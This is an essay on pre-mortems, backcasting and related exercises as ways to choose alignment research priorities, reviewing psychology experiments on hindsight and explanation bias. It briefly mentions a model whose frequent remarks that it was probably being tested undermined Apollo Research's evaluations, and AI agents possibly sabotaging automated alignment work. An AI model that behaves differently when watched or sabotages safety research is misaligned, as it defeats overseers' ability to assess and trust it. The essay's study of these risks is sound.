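# Imagining success and imagining failure as ways to set alignment research priorities

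## Two ways to use an imagined outcome

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Funders and researchers don't have enough people, money and time to work on every open problem, so they have to choose. One way to choose is to imagine that the development of AI went well and ask why, or that it ended in disaster and ask what went wrong. Both methods come from outside AI. Project teams in business use the pre-mortem, in which the leader asks the group to imagine that a plan has failed and each member lists reasons for the failure. Energy and sustainability planners use backcasting, which starts from a desirable future and works back to the steps that lead there.

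Anyone who wants to imagine alignment succeeding first has to decide what "alignment" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three separate ideals in the literature: AI that reliably does the tasks people give it, AI whose use does not worsen harmful social trends, and AI that does not pursue goals against human interests and end up beyond human control. These ideals can conflict. For example, making a language model state fewer falsehoods is progress towards reliability, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its aims any safer. Two groups that imagine different successes could therefore produce opposed research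 lists. The term was first used for highly advanced future systems, and imagined outcomes are most useful for those systems because nobody can study them yet.

### Choosing before the systems exist

Safety methods have to be ready before a developer trains and releases a dangerous system, so researchers have to choose what to work on well before then. The time left may be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company forced to choose would keep its AI systems over the best human research team in the world. They think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They wrote the update for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios. If they are even roughly right, a field that spends two years on the wrong problem won't have time to try another. Bengio and colleagues add that investment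 in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work, and that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks.

In most sciences, experience eventually corrects a bad choice of problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why alignment researchers get much less of this correction. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the opportunity, but they cannot safely give it that opportunity. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a network's internal activity, and have to judge how far the results apply to the powerful system.

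Some of those substitutes have already begun to fail. Bengio and colleagues describe tests of the model Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because the model's outputs so often included remarks that it was probably being tested.

The choice between research directions is harder to check than any single result. Bowkis and colleagues class it among tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. They could correct their mistake because they could run the experiments, but a mistake in alignment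 research might be exposed by the release of a misaligned system.

This argument has a limit because, as Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, researchers can check some alignment work by experiment or by formal methods. Carlsmith also thinks that doing a great deal of this work could help with the "conceptual" remainder. That seems right, but it makes the problem smaller and doesn't remove it. A good experiment can show researchers whether a technique worked in the test, but not whether it was worth a year of their work. To judge that, they need some picture of how things could go, and an imagined outcome is one way to get it.

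### Imagined success, imagined failure and forecasts

Success-conditioned imagining means supposing that the desired outcome has happened and explaining how it came about. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recent scenario with a good outcome. In it, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay it. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader can start from this story and ask what the two governments needed in order to maintain the delay. One plausible answer is a way for each to verify that the other is complying. One research direction that Bengio and colleagues list is hardware mechanisms with which companies or states could prove that they are keeping their commitments. This is not alignment research in the narrow sense, so an imagined success may depend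 on work that nobody in the field counts as theirs.

Failure-conditioned imagining means supposing that the feared outcome has happened and explaining how it came about. Suppose that a company has released a misaligned AI although its safety assessment put the risk low. Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen under one leading plan, in which developers use AI agents to automate more and more of alignment research. They argue that even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work, the assessment could be badly wrong, because its pieces of evidence share assumptions, methods and AI authors, and whoever combines them may treat them as more independent than they are.

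If five tests each miss a misaligned system one time in ten and their misses are independent, all five miss together once in 100,000 cases, but if they all have the same blind spot, they miss together once in ten. This imagined failure points to the research problem of how to combine correlated evidence about safety. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing proposals for using AI to help supervise AI lack a good answer to it.

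Ordinary forecasting starts from present evidence and spreads probability over possible outcomes. Lifland and colleagues, for example, extrapolate several trends in AI progress and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A forecaster estimates P(O), the probability of an outcome O. Someone who imagines the outcome takes O as given and looks for the causes C that best account for it, which is closer to estimating P(C | O), the probability of a cause given the outcome. Someone who gives success a 5 per cent chance can therefore do the same exercise as someone who gives it 80 per cent, and the two may agree on every cause.

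Forecasters have the advantage that they can find out they were wrong. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues published their November 2026 update, their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance, even on its most aggressive settings, to the speed-up in AI progress that they later inferred from an outside evaluator's estimates. They saw the error and moved their forecast dates earlier. Nobody can check a list of reasons for a disaster in 2040 against what actually happens in 2040 in time for the result to be useful.

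### Three features that people run together

An exercise that uses an imagined outcome involves at least three choices, but people who recommend one exercise over another often treat them as a single choice.

One choice is whether the group treats the outcome as certain. In an ordinary critique the members ask what might go wrong, whereas in the pre-mortem described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) they ask what "did" go wrong.

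A group can also choose the direction of its reasoning, either starting from today and moving forward or starting from the outcome and working back through its causes. This choice is independent of whether the group treats the outcome as certain. A novelist who has already decided on the ending may still write the story from the first chapter onwards. An engineer who asks which faulty parts could cause an explosion reasons backward from an event that may never happen. Prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened, combines certainty with backward reasoning, and it can be applied as easily to success as to failure.

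Psychologists have varied whether an imagined outcome is good or bad separately from when it happens. In a study from *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, participants imagined themselves or another person succeeding or failing in the past, the present or the future.

In *The premortem*, Collins summarises an experiment in which Veinott and colleagues found that a pre-mortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. They attributed this to people's certainty that the plan had failed and their attention to reasons for failure. Comparing a pre-mortem with a list of pros and cons changes both factors, so it cannot show which one caused the drop in confidence. Comparing it with a list of cons alone comes closer to isolating the effect of certainty. If certainty accounts for most of the effect, a group could get the same benefit from imagining success.

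The table compares the main procedures. One is the preparade, in which the leader declares that the plan has succeeded. It is the counterpart of the pre-mortem, and some authors call it a promortem.

| Procedure | Outcome treated as certain? | Direction of reasoning | Good or bad outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | No | Mostly forward | Either | Estimate what will happen |
| Pre-mortem | Yes | Backward | Bad | Test an existing plan |
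| Preparade | Yes | Backward | Good | Test an existing plan |
| Backcasting | Yes, as a working assumption | Backward | Good | Build a new plan |

The pre-mortem and backcasting both treat an imagined outcome as certain and work backward from it, though backcasting does so slightly less strictly. They differ in purpose and in whether the outcome is good or bad. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) includes a definition by the method's originator, John Robinson, in which the analyst also works out whether the desired future is physically feasible. A backcast can therefore conclude that the future is out of reach, whereas a team in a pre-mortem does not ask whether its plan could have failed.

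### Testing a plan and building one

Klein's exercise requires an existing plan. It begins after the team has heard the plan and ends with the project manager looking for ways to strengthen it. Backcasting suits groups that do not yet have a plan. DPMC, the New Zealand prime minister's department, recommends it where people do not know how to reach the future they want, or whether they can reach it at all, and says it produces a shared view of the necessary actions. It also advises planners to explore a range of possible futures first, so that the one they choose is not simply a continuation of the present.

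Some alignment developers and researchers already have a plan, such as automating alignment research, and the argument by Bowkis and colleagues is in effect a test of it. There is no agreed plan for the wider question of how the arrival of superintelligence should go, and a scenario like *AI 2040* is an attempt to supply one. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years. But a planner who takes the 2027 forecast seriously has perhaps one year before the first of the systems in question arrives, which leaves little time to build a plan from scratch and makes testing existing plans more urgent.

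Imagining success and imagining failure can each serve either purpose. A group that imagines failure without a plan produces threat models, which describe particular paths by which AI could cause a catastrophe. A group that already has a plan can imagine success, which is called a preparade. A group that imagines success without a plan may arrive at a theory of victory, which is a desired end state for AI together with a plausible strategy for reaching it.

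Comparisons between the two traditions can easily mistake the effect of the purpose for the effect of the imagined outcome. Suppose a laboratory runs a pre-mortem on its existing research programme, then backcasts from a good future without a programme to start from, and the backcast produces more unfamiliar research. Starting from scratch may fully explain the difference, even if imagining success doesn't make people more inventive. A fair comparison would keep the purpose the same and change only whether the imagined outcome is a success or a failure.

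How much a research group should rely on either framing depends on which errors it introduces and which neglected problems it brings up. People who explain how an outcome could happen tend afterwards to think it more likely, which psychologists call explanation bias. A group that spends a day imagining success may also make different errors from one that spends it imagining failure. But an exercise that leaves a group overconfident might still bring up a neglected problem, meaning one that gets little work compared with the difference that solving it would make.

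## What looking back from an imagined future does to the reasons people give

The pre-mortem and the preparade both rely on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event is already over. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published an experiment that counted how many reasons people gave for an event but did not check whether the reasons were right. People who recommend prospective hindsight often justify it with a number from this experiment, saying that it makes people 30 per cent better at working out why an event happened. If that were true, a research group would have a strong reason to put its imagined future in the past tense, whether it imagined success or failure.

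### The 30 per cent figure

In the article that introduced many managers to the pre-mortem, Klein mistakenly wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins, the study Klein cited found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell and her colleagues, who ran the study, did not assess the quality of those reasons.

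Later writers have moved further from the original finding, which was about explaining an event, not predicting one. In *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health research team writes that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%".

Prospective hindsight can increase the number of reasons people give while lowering the share that are good. Suppose a group would normally name ten reasons, four of which point to real dangers, and names thirteen with prospective hindsight. If the three extra reasons are all worthless, the share of good ones falls from 40 to 31 per cent, but the experiment would still show a 30 per cent gain in the number of reasons.

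According to *The pre-mortem*, an online guide to the method, the extra certainty also made more of the reasons concrete and specific. That would help a group that has to act on them, because "the test set leaked into the training data" suggests a remedy, unlike "the evaluations were poor". But specific reasons are not more likely to be correct, since each added detail is another thing that could be false.

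### Certainty and position in time

Telling people that an event has happened makes it certain and also moves it into the past. Collins and *The pre-mortem* both attribute the 30 per cent to certainty. If that is right, the past tense helps mainly because it is a natural way to make people treat an outcome as settled. But comparing "has occurred" with "may occur" changes both certainty and time, so it cannot by itself show that looking back contributes nothing. Other experimenters came closer to changing only the time.

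The idea behind those experiments goes back at least to 1979, when Karl Weick, a theorist of organisations, argued that people find a future event easier to picture if they pretend it is already over. Rollier and Turner (1992) set out the reasoning in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*. Once someone treats the event as finished, they can picture at least one way it came about. Some of the steps will probably resemble things they have done before, which brings past experience to mind. They can then explain the new event with a chain of causes they already know.

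Weick drew on an experiment that Bavelas published in 1973. Bavelas told one group that a professor "will take" a six-week sabbatical trip in Europe and another that a professor "took" one, and asked both to write out the itinerary. The past-tense group wrote much more detailed itineraries, while the other group's were "more fanciful, less detailed, less sensible, and shorter". Neither sentence contains a "may", so the two groups differed mainly in time. They still differed somewhat in certainty, because a future trip can be cancelled. Bavelas measured how detailed each itinerary was, not how many separate reasons people gave for an outcome.

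Sevón reported a similar result in 1984. People explained past economic conditions in Sweden in more detail than possible future ones. This is weaker evidence about imagination, because people know things about the past that they cannot know about the future.

One explanation for the lack of detail is that people fill in the future with whatever usually happens. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) reports four experiments and concludes that people rely more on scripts and stereotypes when they imagine future events than when they think about past ones. A group that asks what might go wrong with a research programme could therefore list the problems that any research programme might have. It is less clear whether pretending that the events have already happened would prevent this, because people have no memories of an invented past to supply unusual details. Bavelas's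 result doesn't fit this explanation well, since his future itineraries were fanciful rather than typical.

*Temporal Perspective and Attributions* followed its study of imagined successes and failures with one in which participants explained their own exam results, with a delay built into the design. It concluded that the stability of the causes people name changes over time. Low ability would be a stable cause of a bad result, and a sleepless night would be an unstable one. A similar shift in an alignment exercise would affect the resulting research list, because a group that blames an imagined disaster on lasting commercial pressure will propose different work from a group that blames one careless release.

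The extra reasons in the 1989 study therefore probably came mostly from treating the outcome as certain. Whether the outcome is set in the past or the future seems to affect how detailed an explanation is and what sort of cause it contains.

### A test with business planners

Most of the early experiments gave students a sentence or two of material. Rollier and Turner tested whether the effect would hold in something closer to real planning. They recruited 64 people with an average of 20 years in business. Forty-one worked for a large information-processing company, and the other 23 were business-school academics who consulted for it.

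Each participant played the vice president for strategic planning at a small technology company, once looking forward and once looking back. Each session lasted about an hour and began with a three-page description of the company and three one-page scenarios about its industry. In the forward session, participants wrote down the strategies they would adopt. In the backward session, they read scenarios written in the past tense, imagined that six years had passed, and reconstructed the strategies that had made the company successful. Rollier and Turner varied the order of the sessions and which of the two companies was used in each.

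Looking back produced an average of 15.0 planning statements, against 13.5 for looking forward. The difference is statistically significant, but at 11 per cent it is much smaller than 30 per cent. Part of the reason may be that participants could not be certain about their imagined past. Each read three scenarios about the same period, and for the software company, one describes a severe shortage of programmers while another describes a fall in demand for them.

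Two retired planning executives then scored all 128 plans on 18 questions about how comprehensive, credible and consistent they were. Scores did not differ significantly between looking forward and looking back on any question. The executives also gave each statement up to ten points. Looking back raised the total, as expected with more statements to add up, but not the average, which suggests that the extra statements were about as good as the rest. Rollier and Turner write in their abstract that the backward plans "were rated higher overall", but they conclude that quality did not improve across the whole sample. The two executives agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.35), so they could have missed a modest improvement.

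Rollier and Turner did find that one part of the sample planned better when looking back than when looking forward. They split the participants by how many past-tense statements each had written, which they took as a sign of how fully the person had entered into the exercise. The half who used the past tense more averaged a total score of 63.2 looking back and 59.8 looking forward, while the other half averaged 54.5 and 56.4. Rollier and Turner infer that looking back helps people with strong imaginations. Another explanation is that the participants who followed the instructions more closely were better planners, since they also scored higher when looking forward. The researchers formed the two halves after seeing what people wrote, and did not design the experiment to compare them.

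Looking back did not help participants list conditions that the company should watch in case it had to change strategy. They listed about as many looking forward (2.6) as looking back (2.5). Rollier and Turner think people have to return to the present to write such a list, which ends the pretence. Klein says a pre-mortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. If so, the team may need a separate forward-looking step to write those signs down.

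Counting statements can also miss a change of mind. Rollier and Turner describe a 1984 field study in which Boland gave managers of a film-lending library accounting reports from an imagined future. He asked them to suppose five years had passed and explain how they had produced the results. One manager turned against activities he had wanted to fund. He said he would have supported them "looking forward", but when he looked back he disliked what had happened. This is one person's account with no comparison group, but a reversal like this could matter more for a group choosing between research programmes than an extra reason would.

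### Planning backward from the goal

Backcasting also reverses the order in which people think, and the effect of that reversal can be tested without asking people to pretend they have reached the goal. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) tested it in *Backward planning* because people tend to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. They suspected that people who plan forward imagine everything going smoothly, and that planning in reverse would disrupt this.

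In four experiments, some participants were told to plan from the last step back to the present, others were told to plan from the first step forward, and a third group got no instruction about direction. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish. Each cell in the table gives the averages for backward planning, forward planning and no instruction, in that order.

| Task | People | Predicted time to spare | Steps in the plan |
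|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 232 students | 31, 43, 45 minutes | 12.9, 11.8, 11.4 |
| Writing an imaginary 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3, 3.4, 3.8 days | 14.6, 14.2, 14.6 |
| A real project due within a month | 147 students | 2.8, 3.9, 4.0 days | 6.8, 5.7, 6.4 |
| A real project due within two weeks | 187 online workers | 2.6, 4.1, 3.3 days | 6.9, 6.3, 7.3 |

Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline than forward planners did in all four experiments. In the last one, Wiese and colleagues asked people two weeks later when they had finished. Among the 125 who had finished, forward planners had overestimated their time to spare by 1.9 days and backward planners by 0.2 days. Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to backward planners' more cautious predictions. By their averages, backward planners also finished about three-quarters of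 a day earlier than forward planners, which accounts for roughly half of the improvement, although the difference in finishing times was not statistically significant.

The evidence that planning backward changes what people think of is weaker. Planning backward clearly increased the number of steps only for the imaginary date. Participants expected more obstacles in the two imaginary tasks but not in the two real ones. Wiese and colleagues pool the four experiments and report a small overall effect on the number of steps, 0.21 standard deviations. But the effect sizes they list for the fourth experiment are almost identical to those for the first. This looks like a copying error, because the fourth experiment's averages show almost no difference in steps. Recalculating the fourth experiment's effect on steps from those averages reduces the pooled effect to about 0.15.

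A rival explanation is that the deadline pulls backward planners' predictions towards it, because they start by thinking about it. Wiese and colleagues reply that such a pull would not change the content of the plans, and that the content did change. But it hardly changed for the real projects, which weakens their reply.

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) found that backward planners were more motivated, felt less time pressure, had higher expectations of reaching their goal and performed better than forward planners. The research included five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. Park and colleagues attribute the result to backward planning helping people think more clearly about the tasks their goal required, especially when the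 goal was complex to plan. Direction made no difference for goals with only a couple of steps, according to the careers website CareerBeacon.

The two teams seem to disagree about obstacles. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?*, an article about Park and colleagues' work, suggests that people who plan backward from a goal assume success, while those who plan forward from the present have to think through what could go wrong. Wiese and colleagues expected the opposite, and backward planners did not anticipate significantly fewer obstacles in any of their four experiments. The teams' other findings are compatible, since a person can become more confident of finishing and also expect to finish later.

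Both teams studied tasks that people know how to do. A student who plans an essay in reverse already knows that it needs reading, drafting and checking. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for aligning a superintelligent system, so planning backward would first have to help people discover the steps. Park and colleagues' finding about complex goals gives some hope that it could, but a complex exam timetable is very different from an unsolved research problem.

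### What a longer list is worth

These experiments give no evidence that looking back helps only with bad outcomes. The professor's trip in Bavelas's experiment was neither good nor bad. Rollier and Turner's participants explained a success. The researchers then suggested, 15 years before Klein's article, that teams on large computer projects imagine that the finished system was a failure, expecting the same technique to bring up more potential problems. They were extrapolating from success to failure, which is reasonable if certainty produces the extra reasons. In that case, the choice of outcome should mostly affect what the reasons are about.

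More reasons can be useful even if they are no better on average. Suppose each reason independently has a 5 per cent chance of identifying a serious problem the group had overlooked. The chance that a list of *n* reasons identifies at least one such problem is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for ten reasons and 49 per cent for thirteen. Rollier and Turner's smaller gain, from 13.5 reasons to 15, raises the chance from 50 to 54 per cent. They make a similar argument using the psychologist Donald Campbell's theory of creativity, in which people who try out more thoughts have more chances of a good one.

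This argument depends on two conditions. The group must be able to recognise the good reason once someone has written it down, which is difficult in alignment research because people lack a clear standard for judging ideas. The reasons must also be reasonably independent. A group that imagines an AI takeover might write that the company was in a hurry, so it shortened its tests, which then missed the deception, so the board approved the release. These four reasons all belong to one threat model, and a group that counted them separately would overestimate how much of the danger it had covered.

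Real hindsight encourages this sort of narrowing. According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), people who know how something turned out tend to fix on one causal explanation and neglect other reasonable ones. They may also think an outcome was likely all along because it is easy to understand. Nobody knows the true cause of an imagined outcome, so a group has less excuse for settling on one. But Weick's explanation of why looking back helps is that a person can picture at least one way the event came about, and a single vivid story would be enough for that. Rollier and Turner's executives did check for breadth, rating plans for comprehensiveness by whether they considered a full range of opportunities, threats and alternatives. Participants who looked back wrote more statements, but their plans did not score significantly higher on comprehensiveness.

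## What explaining an outcome does to belief in it

Explanation bias, the tendency to think an outcome more likely after explaining it, can affect research priorities even if every reason a group lists is sound. A group that has come to expect success may see little need for emergency measures, while one that expects disaster may abandon slow but promising work.

Lee Ross and three colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1977. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes their study. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely.

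Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found that people can come to see an outcome as more likely just by imagining it, without explaining it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, though they did not predict a better season record. Carroll also asked some students in each experiment to explain the event, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

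### Explaining one's own success or failure

Students could do nothing about the election, whereas researchers who imagine that their own programme succeeded have some control over whether it does. In the closest experiment, published in 1981, Steven Sherman and three colleagues told participants about an upcoming anagram task and asked them to explain a hypothetical result. Participants who explained why they had succeeded thought success more likely. According to Hirt and Markman, the exercise also affected what people later did, apparently in the direction of the result they had explained, since the paper is subtitled "From possibility to probability to actuality". In 1985, Campbell and Fairey also found explanation bias when people explained their own futures. They studied later performance too, along with people's self-esteem and whether they put their expectations into words.

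Explaining success can also improve performance, which makes it harder to say how much of the raised expectation is a mistake. Someone who solves more anagrams because they explained their success was partly right to expect more. Park and colleagues' backward planners, who expected more of themselves and then did better, may have benefited in the same way. This could be a reason for a research team to imagine success even if the exercise produces no new ideas.

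That benefit probably doesn't extend far in alignment. Effort and persistence can raise an anagram score within minutes, but a team's confidence has no influence on whether a safety technique works on a system more capable than any it has tested. Confidence might even do harm if it leads the team to stop testing earlier. Imagining failure carries the opposite risk, that a team explaining its own failure might lose heart. Klein's pre-mortem offers some protection because the team goes on to strengthen the plan, while a participant who explains a bad anagram score has no plan to improve.

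### Why explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples or arguments come to mind. Someone who has just explained a Carter victory can recall reasons for one more easily than reasons for a Ford victory. Carroll interpreted the result of the election study this way.

Availability would affect vivid outcomes most. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence. In their example, scientists raised remote risks of contamination from genetically modified organisms in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because the public debate came to treat hypothetical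 dangers as real. An AI takeover is easier to picture than a future in which safety checks worked and nothing dramatic happened. If availability is the main cause, failure stories should distort belief more than success stories, and stories of sudden catastrophe more than stories of gradual catastrophe.

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews the experiments and proposes a different account. In this account, people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence, which Koehler calls adopting a conditional reference frame. The assumption changes how they represent the problem, how they evaluate evidence and what further information they look for. Other possibilities then seem less likely because people don't consider them in the same way. According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat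 a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it, which would explain why Carroll's students did not need to write anything for the effect to occur.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the error easier to see. For an outcome O and a piece of evidence E:

P(O | E) / P(not O | E) = P(O) / P(not O) × P(E | O) / P(E | not O)

The last fraction compares how well the evidence fits the outcome with how well it fits the alternatives. Suppose a group assumes that an AI takeover has happened and then considers the tests in which Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being tested. The remarks fit a takeover well, as an early sign of a system that behaved differently under observation. But they could fit a success just as well, if developers noticed them early and built better tests. If the remarks have a 60 per cent chance of appearing in either future,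 the fraction is 1 and they should not change anyone's belief. A group inside a conditional reference frame pays attention to how well the evidence fits the assumed outcome and neglects how well it fits the alternatives.

People may adopt this frame without being told to. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) studied conditional predictions, such as how likely the price of oil is to pass $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying crude. They found that people overestimate the probability of the stated outcome even when nobody asks them to imagine or explain it. Strategic plans for AI contain many such conditionals, for example "if governments can verify each other's compliance, development will slow down".

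Both accounts broadly predict that a group that spends a week on a success story or a takeover story will end up too confident in whichever outcome it explained. They differ on what would help. If the cause is availability, reading good arguments for the other outcome should correct the overconfidence. If Koehler is right, the extra reading may make it worse, because the group will fit whatever it reads into its story. Waiting a few days may not help either. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Craig Anderson in which people were still more confident of a theory a week after explaining it.

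The bias also extends to the parts of a story. A group might write that developers avoided disaster because they could detect deception in a model's internal activity. Its members may then think both that disaster is less likely and that this technique is more likely to work. The change in their view of the technique matters more for research priorities, and it can happen just as easily when they write a story in which disaster happens because developers lacked the technique.

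### Explaining a second outcome

Learning may account for some of the effect of explaining an outcome, but not all of it. Someone who had never seen how a takeover could happen, and then finds a plausible route, has a reason to raise their estimate. But in Hirt and Markman's first experiment, 307 students received the same information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, balanced so that it favoured no conclusion about whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Students who explained why risk-takers do better then estimated an average correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success. Those who explained why risk-takers do worse estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. The first two groups drew opposite conclusions from identical evidence, so the explaining must have misled at least one of them.

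The experiment's main purpose was to find out why counter-explanation works. Counter-explanation means explaining a second, different outcome after the first, and earlier researchers had found that it reduces explanation bias. Hirt and Markman compared three accounts of how:

- People might split the difference between the two outcomes they have explained.
- They might become confused and choose the middle of the scale as a way of saying that they don't know.
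- They might realise that the question is more open than they thought, and start considering further outcomes, including ones nobody has asked them to explain. Hirt and Markman favoured this account.

The firefighter results count against the first two. Students rated the relationship from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive). The averages were 5.9 for those who had explained only a negative relationship, 8.1 for no relationship and 10.1 for a positive one. If students who explained two relationships had split the difference, the average should have been about 7.0 for negative and none, and about 9.1 for positive and none. Both groups averaged between 8.2 and 8.6, close to the 8.2 of students who explained nothing. Confused students should have clustered around 7, the middle of the scale, and felt less sure of their answers, but these students did neither.

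In the second experiment, 548 students read about a forthcoming game between two invented football teams, Norwood and Medway. Some explained two versions of the same result, such as a narrow Norwood win and then an easy one. The facts they remembered still favoured the team whose wins they had explained, but their predictions did not differ significantly from those of students who had explained nothing. This counts against the simplest version of the availability account, in which people judge by the facts they recall most easily. It also suggests that a group might reduce its bias by writing two different takeover stories. However, Hirt and Markman reminded students before the second explanation that the game had not been decided, which may itself have reduced the bias.

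Their third experiment used a real contest. In May and June 1993 they recruited 115 people who followed baseball and gave them information about the seven teams in one major league division. Most participants imagined that the Montreal Expos had finished first and explained how it happened, and some then did the same for another team. Every participant estimated the Expos' chance of winning and predicted each team's final place. The Florida Marlins were in their first season, and hardly anyone thought they could win.

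| What participants explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win | Average predicted place, Expos | Average predicted place, Phillies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Expos win | 69% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Expos win, then Cardinals win | 45% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then Cubs win | 51% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Expos win, then Marlins win | 64% | 2.3 | 3.3 |

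Explaining a win by a plausible rival removed most or all of the bias, but explaining a Marlins win had no significant effect. The last column is the best evidence for the account Hirt and Markman favoured. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time, and people who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win moved the Phillies up in their predictions, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. Explaining a plausible rival's win seems to have reminded them that the race was open.

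The Marlins result implies that counter-explanation helps the most one-sided groups least. Researchers who think a takeover is about as likely as a Marlins victory could write a takeover story after their success story and remain just as confident. The same applies to researchers who consider success almost impossible. For the exercise to help, each group would need a version of the other outcome that its members find believable.

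The shift from 46 to 69 per cent in the baseball experiment multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If a week spent on a takeover story had the same effect on someone who began at 10 per cent, it would raise that person's estimate to about 22 per cent. Nobody has measured this for AI, and the shift could be smaller among experts. Participants who knew more about baseball gave the Expos lower chances after explaining their win, and football knowledge reduced the bias in a similar way. But those participants could draw on many past seasons, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

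### Breaking an outcome into parts

Counter-explanation returned people's estimates to about what they would have been without the exercise, but those estimates were themselves inaccurate. Participants who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46 per cent chance while ranking the Phillies slightly higher. If they had given the Phillies even the same chance, only 8 per cent would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible. Asking about the Expos by name seems to have raised the estimate.

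Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains errors of this sort. People assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For a hypothesis H and its alternative A, the theory gives the judged probability as:

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Here s stands for support, the strength of the evidence a person finds for a description. Breaking a description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support. Suppose someone finds 4 units of support for "AI development goes well" and 4 for "it goes badly", and so gives each a 50 per cent chance. They then split the bad outcome into a takeover, a war and everything else, and find 2 units for each. The bad outcome now has 6 of the 10 units, so they give it a 60 per cent chance, although they have learned nothing new about AI.

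Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 doctors at Stanford by describing a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50 per cent. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. They put gastroenteritis at 16 per cent, while the doctors who saw the shorter list put it at 31 per cent.

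The longer list may have improved the doctors' judgement by reminding them of diagnoses they had overlooked. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting broad categories into specific possibilities for that reason. But their second study shows that estimates can be too high when each possibility is judged separately. In that study, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates added up to 164 per cent, although only one of the four outcomes could happen. A group that assessed AI scenarios one at a time could likewise give every scenario too high a chance.

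Unpacking can also change what people decide to do. In another study, Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students that a patient's headache and fever could have many causes. Of those given sinusitis as the only example, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent of those also given four more serious conditions. Listing imagined disasters could similarly increase support for research that addresses them.

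Unpacking can make either success or failure look likelier, depending on which outcome the group divides up. Pre-mortems ask for many separate reasons for failure, so they should mostly make failure look likelier. A backcast usually produces steps along one route, all of which must work, so each added step should lower the estimated chance of success. If a plan needs five steps and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 59 per cent chance. A group that treats the steps as separate reasons to expect success is making a mistake that support theory does not describe.

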